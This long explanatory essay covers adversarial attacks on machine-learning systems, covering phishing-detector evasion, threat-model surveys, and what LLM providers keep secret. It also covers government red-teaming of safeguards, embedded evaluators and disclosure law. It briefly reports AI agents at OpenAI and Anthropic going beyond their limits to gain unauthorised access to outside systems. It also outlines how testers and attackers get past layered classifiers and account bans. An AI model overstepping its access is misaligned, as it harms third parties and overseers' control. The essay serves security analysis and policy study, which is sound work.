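A phishing page imitates a company's website to steal passwords. A security company let Apruzzese and colleagues examine the records of its phishing detector, which uses several image classifiers to check logos, login forms and resemblance to real sites. The detector sends pages it can't classify confidently to human analysts. In July 2022, it sent them 9,174 pages imitating the 40 most popular targets, out of hundreds of thousands it had processed.

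Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these pages to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. The rest were unlike the training data for other reasons, such as a company having a new logo. Of the 100, 25 changed the style of the company's name, 23 blurred the logo, 20 cropped it, 16 left out the name and 13 left out the logo. Others stretched the logo, put patterns behind it or misspelled words like "password". Phishers have used such tricks against text-recognition software for decades. To use them, phishers need to know that software checks the logo, but they don't need to know its parameters.

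The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out that attackers used gradients, because nobody can reliably tell from a finished page whether its maker calculated the changes or guessed them. The sample is also most likely to miss the best attacks, because it contains only pages that the detector was uncertain about. A page that the detector confidently accepted would never have reached the analysts.

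These phishers also get little feedback. To test a page, a phisher would have to subscribe to the company's product, visit the page and wait to see whether it appears on a blocklist. Spammers on Facebook have a similar problem. Facebook checks for automated activity, then for fake or stolen accounts, then for unusual behaviour, and only then checks the post's content. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which check stopped the post, and the same post may get a different response the next time. One of the researchers works for Facebook's owner, Meta, and the description includes no figures for how much spam gets through. But it shows why an attack that needs thousands of quick queries is harder to carry out on a whole service than on a single model.

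### Attackers who can make large changes

Most studies of adversarial examples let the attacker change an image only slightly. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real product whose attackers would need changes that nobody could notice, and found no compelling example. The attackers they describe have other limits, or none:

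- Someone illegally streaming a boxing match has to get past a copyright detector. He can crop the picture or film a television screen, because his viewers want the match and will put up with it.
- A spammer can draw an advertisement from scratch, so there is no original image for it to resemble.
- The author of a malicious program can rewrite it however he likes, as long as it still does its job.
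- A thief with a stolen phone can show its face recognition anything at all.

Researchers often justify their work with the example of stickers that make a self-driving car misread a stop sign. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker could knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle. They call their examples sketches and accept that subtlety can help, since an attack that nobody notices may work for longer, but it is rarely essential.

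How much it helps to keep a model's parameters secret depends on how much the attacker can change the input. An attacker who has to guess which way to change an input needs a much larger change than one who knows the parameters. This is a severe handicap if the change has to be invisible, but hiding the parameters may do little to stop a spammer who can replace the whole picture.

### What researchers assume and what outsiders can reach

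Apruzzese and colleagues also read the 88 papers on attacks and defences that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 89% considered only neural networks. Images were used in 63%, while 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion. About 80% tested a model without the rest of its system. One in five tested a system in real use, but none of those systems hid its decisions from users the way the phishing detector does.

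Suciu and colleagues complained about inconsistent uses of "black-box", and these papers also use "white-box" inconsistently. An attacker who knows everything except the training data is "grey-box" in one paper and "white-box" in another.

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry about what outsiders can access. The most common arrangement, at 32.8%, let outsiders send inputs and see outputs but gave them neither the model nor the training data. Another 25.1% gave outsiders no access. Only 4.1% let them both see the model and send it inputs, which a white-box evasion attack requires.

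Grosse's team compared the number of queries outsiders can make with the number that published attacks need. The first column of figures gives shares of all 271 respondents, and the other two give numbers of papers from earlier surveys.

| Queries | Allowed in practice | Needed by black-box evasion | Needed by model stealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | | |
| Fewer than 100 | about 16% | 2 papers | 5 papers |
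| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 papers | 9 papers |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 paper | 16 papers |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | none | 10 papers |
| Unlimited | about 16% | | |
| No answer | 19.1% | | |

About 24% of the systems in Grosse and colleagues' sample allow at least 1,000 queries, which is slightly more than half of the systems known to allow any. An attack that needs 1,000 queries works within the limits of all these systems, including those that allow unlimited queries. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers are too generous to attackers, because few systems set their limit at the number of queries most attacks need. That comparison is a little unfair to the researchers because it leaves out systems that allow more queries than an attack needs.

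Their criticism is stronger for poisoning. In 13 of the 16 poisoning papers covered by an earlier survey, the attacker altered 10% to 30% of the training data, and in the other three he altered more. Only 6.6% of the practitioners said outsiders could access their training data. But an attacker may not need direct access if a company collects data from public sources. Among companies that kept their training data closed, 47.1% used no public data, but 10% took more than three-quarters of their data from public sources. The practitioner survey doesn't show how much planted data the companies' quality checks would catch.

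Almost half of the respondents (48.1%) start from somebody else's model and train it further on their own data. If the original model is public, an attacker can download it and use it as a good starting point for a surrogate.

The survey answers describe the access that practitioners know they give, so they leave out leaks. The survey ran in the spring and summer of 2023 and excluded people who said they worked only with products like ChatGPT. The access a company gave had no significant correlation with how much the respondent knew about security. Many of these limits on access may therefore be by-products of how the company does business, and a new product or pricing plan could remove them. Grosse and colleagues warn against basing a security assessment on settings that are easy to change.

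### Incidents that never reach the records

Published incident counts vary widely because studies count different things. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, collected 32 AI security incidents from earlier reports and their own enquiries. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) cites one study with 89 real-world attack scenarios and another with 500 attacks. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) links 320 incidents to AI companies, but its source also covers discrimination and misinformation.

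MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques and 33 case studies in the autumn 2025 version, and EC-Council, which trains security staff, gives a later count of 170 techniques and 57 case studies. MITRE grades the evidence for each technique, and "feasible" means that it has worked in research, so the catalogue's growth doesn't show that crime grew at the same rate. In May 2026, MITRE added a filter to its website so that users can separate established threats from emerging ones.

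These records also miss some kinds of attack more than others. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, relies on journalists, users and researchers to submit cases. A criminal who has got past a filter has no reason to report it, and the filter's owner may never notice. When Apruzzese and colleagues searched the database in 2022, it held more than 1,600 reports. They found two by searching for "evasion" and six by searching for "adversarial machine learning". Nobody knows what proportion of such attacks victims discover and publish, but if it is one in a thousand, these few reports could represent several thousand attacks.

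Newer work hasn't solved this. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) says that companies lack clear ways to detect model theft and manipulated inputs or to trace who was responsible. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) note that EU law requires certain AI systems' logs to be kept for at least six months, but an attacker who corrupts a system gradually may go unnoticed for longer. They write that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen passwords and supply-chain attacks to sophisticated attacks on models, but they cite Apruzzese's and Grosse's groups for this, so it isn't independent confirmation.

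The incident records are better evidence about which failures are common. Many of the 32 incidents in the 2024 collection happened because someone neglected basic security or privacy practices. A company can act on that finding without knowing how many sophisticated attacks the collection missed.

### Attackers change methods when the cost changes

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a phishing page earns a criminal $300. Cropping the logo costs him $20 of work and a gradient attack would cost $500, so he crops the logo. If the company improves its logo detector so that cropping no longer works, he gives up, because a gradient attack would cost more than he would earn. If the page earns $1,000 instead, he switches to the gradient attack and still makes $500. Before the improvement, the company's records would have looked the same in both cases, with many cropped logos and no gradient attacks.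 The company could learn from them which method was cheapest, but not whether its detector could withstand the next one.

Contestants in a 2021 competition behaved similarly. They had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked, and they could see the probability each detector returned. The rules rewarded using few queries. Four teams succeeded with every page, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winners had planned to copy the detectors, which takes many queries, but say they switched to editing the pages by hand when they saw how few queries the leader had used.

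The query counts are a misleading measure of effort. The third-place entrant worked alone and finished on day 12, while the two winners finished on day 42. Apruzzese and colleagues estimate that the winners spent eight times as much time as the third-place entrant. That is probably too high, because the winners made their first submission on day 31 and had been waiting to see what others did. The fourth team made by far the most queries, but it probably automated them and may have worked the least.

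In a malware competition the year before, the winning attackers hid each of 50 malicious programs inside another program, and all 50 got past every detector. The best detector stopped 77% of all the malware that contestants submitted. It had an extra defense against attackers who probe it with repeated queries, but its designers had not prepared for this simple trick.

### When expertise gets cheaper

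In the example, the criminal whose page earned $300 gave up because a gradient attack cost $500. If an AI assistant can do most of the work and the cost falls to $100, the attack becomes profitable even though the detector has not changed and no secret has leaked.

Real costs may be falling in a similar way. In a 2022 discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, said that the main expense is building a tool that produces many different attacks with nothing obvious in common for a defender to recognise, rather than calculating an adversarial example. Building such a tool is a programming job, and AI models have become much better at programming since then.

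The 2026 evidence on attackers' skill mostly concerns computer intrusion in general. Anthropic's post *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) describes 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic expects that it will become harder to judge how dangerous users are from what they ask a model to do. It expects dangerous users to differ from others in the software they build around the model so that it can carry out several stages of an attack by itself. One espionage campaign received the highest risk score although it used about as many techniques as medium-risk attackers. The post covers only cases that Anthropic caught and could describe in enough detail, so it doesn't show how common such attackers are. Pustozerova and colleagues also mention recent incidents in which AI agents at OpenAI and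 Anthropic went beyond their intended limits and gained unauthorised access to outside systems. At least some intrusions no longer need a human expert at every step.

Direct evidence is scarcer for attacks on models. GPT-4 wrote the code that broke AI-Guardian in 2023, but Carlini, an expert, told it what to write. In the 2025 tests of language model defences, the automated attack succeeded in fewer scenarios than the human contestants did. These results suggest that AI has reduced the work an expert attack takes, but they don't show by how much or how many criminals know this.

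AI assistance can help an attacker train a surrogate from the little he has, which makes a partial leak more useful to him, but it doesn't give him a company's private email or the weights on its server. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker is an expert in the general field, such as web pages or malware, and stating separately what he knows about the particular system. That is sensible now that skill is becoming easier to buy. A spam filter that is safe only because spammers can't program well could become unsafe even if the company makes no mistakes.

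## What do providers of large language models keep secret?

Companies that sell access to large language models face both ordinary criminals who use simple tricks and skilled attackers who study the system. They publish some parts of their systems, summarise others and withhold the rest. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the parameters of their main models, usually called the weights, on their own servers. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, lets anyone download its weights. The table compares what the four companies did in 2025.

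| Part | Anthropic (Claude) | OpenAI (GPT and o-series) | Google (Gemini) | DeepSeek (V3 and R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Withheld | Withheld, apart from the separate gpt-oss models | Withheld, apart from the separate Gemma models | Published |
| Training data | Outline only | Outline only | Outline only | Outline only |
| System prompt of the chat app | Published, without some tool instructions | Withheld | Withheld | None, according to DeepSeek, which published its prompts for files and web search |
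| Reasoning text | Summarised when long | Summarised | Summarised | Shown in full |
| Token probabilities | Withheld | The likeliest tokens, but not for reasoning models | The likeliest tokens, on its cloud platform | Anyone with the weights can calculate them |
| Safeguard classifiers | Method published, classifiers withheld | Design described, classifiers withheld | Outline only | Filter on its own service described, but not included in the download |

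None of the four released its training data, so "open" describes DeepSeek's weights, not the whole system. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, but did not list the sources. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* records that Anthropic's web crawler identifies itself and respects website owners' requests to stay away. Owners can use this to keep their sites out, but an attacker learns little from it about Claude's training data.

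### The reasons for withholding

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. When OpenAI launched its first such model in September 2024, it hid this text, citing user experience, competitive advantage and the wish to monitor it for misbehaviour. Monitoring works best if the company doesn't train the model to make its reasoning presentable, but the company may then not want customers to read it. Anthropic showed Claude's reasoning in full in February 2025, while warning that attackers might use it to plan better jailbreaks. In May, with its next generation of models, it began to condense the longer passages. DeepSeek, by contrast, gave R1 a licence that explicitly allows other developers to train on its outputs.

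Both positions make sense given what each company sells. Reasoning text is valuable for distillation, and in Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments it also reduced the number of queries attackers needed. DeepSeek had already given away the model that a copier would want to imitate.

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave two general reasons for not publishing everything about its safety work: some of the information could help malicious users, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic loses money if a rival learns how much computing power a model took, but its safeguards work as well as before. A safeguard does become weaker if a would-be attacker learns exactly where a classifier's decision boundary lies.

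The weights matter for both reasons, because anyone who has them can copy the product and run it without its safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic said that it had begun limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold Claude's weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the weights fill one terabyte and the limit is one megabyte per second. A thief who has broken in would need more than 11 days to copy them, which gives the company time to notice. The limit works only because the weights are so large, so it would not protect a system prompt, which a thief could copy in an instant.

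### When anyone can download the weights

A company that publishes its weights gives up most of its ways to respond to an attack. It can't replace a leaked secret, limit anyone's queries or close an account. If it releases a corrected model, people who downloaded the old one can keep using it, as Meta found after its first LLaMA model leaked. Separate classifiers don't help much either. DeepSeek filters conversations on its own service, but someone running the model at home can leave the filter out.

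A downloaded model keeps its trained tendency to refuse harmful requests, but the attacker can remove that tendency with further training. A safeguard for an open-weight model therefore has to withstand a white-box attacker who has unlimited attempts and can change the parameters. Nobody has shown that refusal training can withstand such an attacker.

Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tested how much harm an attacker could do after removing the refusals. Its researchers trained the larger model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. This version was still weaker than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "high" level of risk, and in biology it was only slightly ahead of other open models. OpenAI could therefore argue for release without claiming that the refusals would last. But the argument depends on how well the researchers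 imitated an attacker, and OpenAI can't withdraw the model if somebody later makes it more dangerous than they did.

Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers removed texts about hazardous biology from the training data. The resulting models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such texts, far more than most earlier safeguards had. They could still use the information if someone supplied it in a prompt, so filtering hinders an attacker much less if they already have the right documents.

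Open weights also let outsiders find problems that the developer missed, and let a hospital run a model without sending patients' records to another company. But once the developer releases the weights, it can never again assume they are secret.

### What government testers received

Companies with closed models can give selected testers more access than they give customers. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described working this way with two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

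OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what the British team received for its tests of safeguards against biological misuse:

- prototypes of safeguards that OpenAI had not released
- "helpful-only" versions of the models, with certain guardrails removed
- OpenAI's internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse
- the reasoning text of the models that monitor conversations
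- test configurations with particular safeguards switched off

OpenAI also turned off the system that bans accounts. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar access. Its testers received versions of Claude ranging from unprotected to fully protected, along with the design of the safeguards, a record of known weaknesses and the detailed content policy. They could also see the classifiers' scores as they worked, whereas a customer would see at most that the system had blocked something. Anthropic says this access let the testers concentrate on promising areas "rather than searching blindly for weaknesses."

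Switching off individual safeguards saves a tester a lot of work. Suppose a system has three layers, each of which stops 90% of attacks independently of the others. A tester facing all three succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. A tester who can try each layer alone succeeds about once in ten attempts on each, and can study what worked. Real layers aren't independent, since an attack that gets past one may help against the next, so attacks may get through the combined system more often than once in 1,000 attempts.

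The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports between May and August 2025. OpenAI fixed some of the problems in its products, changed how it enforced its policies and retrained some of its classifiers. One discovery led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards instead of blocking a single attack. UK AISI and NIST, which houses CAISI, confirmed the work but referred readers to the companies' posts, so most of the published detail comes from the companies being tested.

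### What the tests show about outsiders

AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* argued for giving evaluators somewhat deeper access than users will have, because if a tester with that access can't get past a safeguard, outsiders with less access will probably find it hard too. The post's complaint that companies barely used outside evaluators is now out of date, but this argument still holds. However, the tester may miss the best attack.

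CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer, shows how easily that can happen. The team found two security flaws and at first believed that attackers couldn't use them because other parts of the product blocked the way. It later combined the flaws with an attack on the model itself, and the combined attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. If the team had stopped after its first analysis, it would have reported the flaws as harmless, and OpenAI would have had less reason to fix them quickly.

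A successful attack by a privileged tester is harder to interpret. OpenAI points out that real attackers would not have the information UK AISI had, and that some of the failures would be much harder for them to find. That is fair, but using an attack once it has been found may require no special access, so an outsider who hears about it or finds it by chance could be as dangerous as the tester.

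Some tests don't measure the public product. In a post about cyber evaluations, OpenAI (2026) explains that testers sometimes lower a model's safeguards to find out what it can do. The results show what an attacker might gain from stealing the weights or defeating every safeguard, but not how often a customer could do so. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, makes a broader criticism in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). He says it is very difficult to make sure that results are very informative outside the specific settings of the test.

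### Accounts as a limit on queries

OpenAI reports that by the end of UK AISI's tests, developing an attack that worked against the whole system took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. An ordinary customer who set off that many would probably lose their account, and the testers could continue only because OpenAI had turned off the bans. OpenAI therefore relies partly on its classifiers and partly on limiting how often an attacker can practise against them.

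This second layer matters more now that research has found that safeguards can be defeated even when they reveal only whether they blocked a request. A provider that already hides its classifier's scores can't hide much more, since customers will notice when they don't get an answer. It can still penalize each blocked request by counting it against the customer's account.

In a hypothetical example, an attacker triggers 500 flags while developing an attack, and the provider closes an account at its fifth flag, so the attacker needs 100 accounts. If the classifier wrongly flags one in 1,000 ordinary requests, the provider would also close the accounts of about 3,700 of every million innocent customers who send 1,000 requests each. Closing accounts at the tenth flag would reduce that to fewer than one in a million, but the attacker would then need only 50 accounts.

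The calculation assumes that all users are equally likely to be falsely flagged. A biologist who asks legitimate questions about viruses will be falsely flagged much more often than a customer who wants recipes, so a provider may need human reviewers or separate arrangements for such users.

Needing a hundred accounts may not stop a serious attacker. The distillation campaign that Anthropic reported in February 2026 used about 24,000. The provider has to link accounts that belong to the same person, using payment details, network addresses or similarities between their requests, and the attacker will try to make them look unrelated. The strength of this protection depends on the price of a convincing new account, which has nothing to do with the model and can change without the provider noticing.

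### Evaluators inside the companies

Government testers mostly looked for ways around safeguards. In 2026, after AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems, the companies promised to give outsiders a different kind of access, to check how they train and supervise their models.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress in AI capabilities and, as Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to admitting independent evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that evaluators would get desks, access badges, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams, and could publish "without editorial control". The company could remove sensitive information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO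 Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "employee-like access" was a good idea and said OpenAI would do the same.

In June, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with access to the model's raw reasoning text and a version without guardrails. This access went well beyond earlier practice, but METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. An evaluator can also see evidence that its readers can't check. METR's *Updated Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section* (2026) notes that the section of Anthropic's risk report under review relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a survey of how staff used the models.

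Negotiations over the new arrangements were difficult. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, unnamed people familiar with the talks say that as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication. The companies feared evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve whole reports.

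On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They still can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. Other evaluators are more restricted. SecureBio, for example, which works on biological risks, has a narrow task and needs approval to publish.

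Anthropic withholds its models' architecture even from people it trusts with nearly everything else. Queries have revealed parts of other companies' architectures, so safeguards shouldn't depend on keeping the architecture secret. Commercial value is a more likely reason for hiding it than security.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's list of what they may receive, which includes unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and conversations with researchers. Each has its own task:

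- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will assess the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

OpenAI restricts outside researchers more tightly than Anthropic does. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), Apollo's access covers agreed models, periods and questions, and OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may report any refusal to confirm.

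Critics say this isn't what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but notes that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

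Evaluators' independence is a problem at Anthropic too. Anthropic named Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, while a group of evaluators has argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

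These evaluators can find out whether a company's claims about its models are true. They aren't mainly trying to get past safeguards from outside, so even a favourable report would be weak evidence that the safeguards would stop a spammer or a spy.

### The arguments for and against disclosure

In *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) present the computer security community's case for openness and ask how far it applies to AI. Like Saltzer and Schroeder, they object to relying on secrecy, though they accept that it can make an attack harder. They also worry that secrecy harms the design over time, because outsiders can't report flaws in something they aren't allowed to examine, and designers who expect no scrutiny have less reason to be careful.

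They recommend that developers publish a threat model that also states which attacks a system is not meant to withstand. A customer could then see, for example, that a filter was designed on the assumption that attackers can't access its scores, and could avoid using it where they might. The developer could disclose this assumption without publishing the filter. If somebody later proved the assumption wrong, everyone who relied on it would know they had a problem.

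Hall and colleagues also compare AI companies' treatment of researchers with the early history of computer security, when people who reported flaws risked legal threats. Many AI services' terms of use still prohibit or discourage the tests needed to find such flaws. Hall and colleagues cite the team that extracted part of OpenAI's models as an example of researchers who had to redact their findings.

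The same paper contains some of the better arguments for withholding information. A designer of ordinary software can publish the program and keep the users' data private, but in a trained model the data shapes the program, so publishing the weights may expose personal information. Publishing the measure that a system optimises can also make the system easier to game, and Hall and colleagues find no good parallel in computer security. They therefore don't ask companies to reveal everything, and treat openness as a way of deciding what to tell whom.

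Companies can disclose in stages, as security researchers do when they report a flaw privately before publishing it. In *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, Anthropic promised to share with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, its approach to a classifier for nuclear misuse. Other developers can then build something similar without Anthropic publishing the details.

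### What the law lets developers redact

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. In the official template, developers must list the most heavily used web domains but need not list every source, partly to protect trade secrets. They must also keep technical documentation for the authorities. Developers of most open-source models are exempt from the documentation requirement but must still publish the summary.

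A voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed in 2025, adds rules for the most capable models. The companies publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where the public needs the information to assess or reduce serious risks. They may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The EU's AI Office receives the fuller versions.

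California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and a report when they release a new frontier model. They may redact information where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. For each redaction, they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and they must keep the unredacted information for five years.

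Neither set of rules requires a company to publish its weights, system prompts or classifiers. Both allow redactions to protect commercial value as well as safety, but a commercial reason does not show that the information would help an attacker. California requires companies to give a reason for redactions, so readers can see which kind of secret a company claims to be keeping.

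## How should one decide what the attacker knows?

A company that withholds part of a system still has to decide how far to rely on that part staying secret. It can work this out in five steps:

1. List the secrets. Name each part of the system that the protection needs an attacker not to know, such as the features, the parameters or a threshold.
2. For each one, estimate how likely it is to leak during the system's life, and how long it would take to notice the leak and replace the secret.
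3. Test the system against attackers with different amounts of knowledge, always including one who knows everything.
4. Report the results for every level of knowledge, not just the best or worst.
5. Choose the design with the lowest expected loss, then check whether the company could survive its worst one.

### Estimating leaks

A secret with a 7% chance of leaking each year has about a 20% chance of leaking within three years (1 − 0.93³). Nobody can measure such a risk precisely, but the company knows how many people can copy the file and whether it runs on customers' devices. If customers have the file, as they did with Cylance's antivirus software, the designer should assume that an attacker will read it.

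The number of secrets matters too. Schneier (2002), in *Secrecy, Security, and Obscurity*, argues that a system becomes more fragile with every secret that would break it if leaked. If a system has five such secrets, each with an independent 5% chance of leaking, the chance that at least one leaks is about 23%. If the attacker instead needs all five, the extra secrets help the defender, though not much when one employee has access to them all.

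A company can't replace a secret until it notices the leak. Aitel (2004), of the security company Immunity, pointed out that people can tell whether somebody stole their chair today but not whether somebody broke into their computer.

### An invented fraud detector

Suppose a payment company is choosing between two fraud detectors. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Fraudsters get past model A 5% of the time while its parameters are secret and 60% of the time once they leak. They get past model B 12% of the time either way. If q is the chance that the parameters have already leaked when a fraudster makes an attempt, the average success rate against A, in percent, is

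5(1 − q) + 60q = 5 + 55q.

At q = 20%, this is 16%, so B is better. The two models are equally good when 5 + 55q = 12, which gives q = 7/55, or about 12.7%.

If the parameters have a 20% chance of leaking at some point in the model's life, q is less than 20%, because fraudsters have them only after the leak. If the leak is equally likely at any time and the company never notices it, fraudsters then have the parameters for half of the model's life on average. That makes q about 10% and their success rate against A 10.5%, so A is better. If the model's life is three years and the company would replace it within three months of a leak, q falls below 2%. But replacing the model works only if retraining changes the parameters enough.

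The company should also test the levels between total ignorance and full knowledge.

| What the fraudster knows | Success against A | Success against B |
|---|---|---|
| Only that a detector exists | 5% | 12% |
| The features | 8% | 12% |
| The features and a sample of old transactions | 35% | 12% |
| Everything | 60% | 12% |

A fraudster can train a surrogate model on a sample of old transactions, and far more employees may have access to them than to the model file. If the chances of meeting these four fraudsters are 75%, 5%, 10% and 10%, the average success rate against A is about 13.7%, so B is better again. A company that had tested only the first and last levels would have chosen the wrong model.

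If the fully informed attacker does worse than the one with a surrogate, the tester used a poor attack. The 12% success rate against model B depends on how hard the tester tried. If a better attack succeeds 20% of the time, the break-even point rises from 12.7% to about 27%.

### Lost accuracy, uncertainty and ruin

Return to the simpler version with two levels of knowledge, and suppose fraudsters make 1,000 attempts a year, worth $500 each. Model A loses $25,000 a year while it is secret and $300,000 once it leaks. Model B loses $60,000, but it also blocks 5,000 more honest payments than A does, at a cost of $4 each, which brings its total to $80,000. The models now break even when

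25,000 + 275,000q = 80,000, so q = 20%.

B's lost accuracy has raised the break-even point from 12.7% to 20%. But fraudsters will probably try more often once they know how to succeed. If a leak triples the number of attempts against A, A's yearly loss after the leak is $900,000 and the break-even point falls to about 6%.

If the company thinks q is equally likely to be 5% or 35%, and attempts don't increase after a leak, it can use the average, 20%, because the expected loss rises linearly with q. Both models then cost $80,000 a year on average. But if the company could find out the true value of q, it would choose A at 5% and B at 35%, and its average cost would fall to about $59,400. It should therefore be willing to pay up to about $20,600 a year for a security audit that revealed q.

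Average cost is a poor guide when one loss could bankrupt the company. At q = 5%, model A costs $38,750 a year on average, less than half as much as B. But if the company has only $200,000 in reserve, choosing A means accepting a 5% chance of bankruptcy. It should choose B or find a way to cap its losses, for example by having staff check payments once fraud passes $100,000. A supplier that sells the same model to 100 banks has a similar problem, since one leak would expose all of them at once.

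### When does secrecy help the defender?

Secrecy also reduces outside scrutiny, which the example has so far left out. Several writers on computer security have tried to work out when this loss matters more than the protection secrecy gives.

Schneier treats whether a system depends on a secret and whether to publish it as separate questions. He argues that publishing a design helps if many capable people are willing to examine it, and if others on the same side need to build similar systems and can learn from it. He would keep missile guidance algorithms secret because they fail the second condition. Image classifiers and language models meet the first condition, since many researchers study attacks on them. A bank's fraud detector probably doesn't, because few outsiders have the data to examine it properly. Publishing its design could also help fraudsters as well as other banks.

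Schneier also explains that cryptography is unusual because its designers can compress all the necessary secrets into a key. Airline security has dozens of secrets, from the design of the cockpit door to the settings of the bomb detectors, and nobody can combine them into one. In this respect, a learned system is more like airline security than cryptography.

Swire (2004), in *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, announced a model meant to reconcile two clichés, "there is no security through obscurity" and "loose lips sink ships." Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, describes one of its variables, L, as the amount an attacker learns from each attack. Secrecy lasts longer when L is low. Swire conceded in a comment on Shostack's blog that L is often hard to estimate. For a learned system, testers can at least measure how much an attacker using known attacks learns from each query.

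Objecting to one of Swire's examples, Aitel said that an attacker can run a program as many times as he likes. Swire replied that the attacker can't if the program runs on somebody else's system and he doesn't have continuous access to it. This reply holds for a model on its owner's server with a strict limit on queries, but not for a model that anyone can download. Swire also accepted that there is less reason to withhold information if attackers need only a rough version of it. That is often true of learned systems, because an inaccurate surrogate can be good enough for an attack.

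Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, argued that in an ideal world secrecy makes no difference. In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, he starts from a standard result about software testing. After t hours of testing, with every discovered bug fixed, the chance that the next test causes a failure is about K/t, where K depends on the quality of the original code. If secrecy makes bugs λ times harder to find, an attacker's chance falls to K/(λt). But if the people testing the software for its owner also lack access to the design, their t hours achieve only as much as t/λ hours would have done. The attacker's chance is therefore

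K / (λ · t/λ) = K/t,

the same as for an open system.

Anderson assumes that there are many independent bugs, that people find them at random, and that the owner fixes each one immediately. Learned systems fit these conditions badly:

- Their errors aren't independent, and different models even share many of them.
- Attackers don't search at random if they can follow a gradient.
- The owner often can't fix an error. Retraining a classifier on one adversarial image may leave countless similar images that still fool it.

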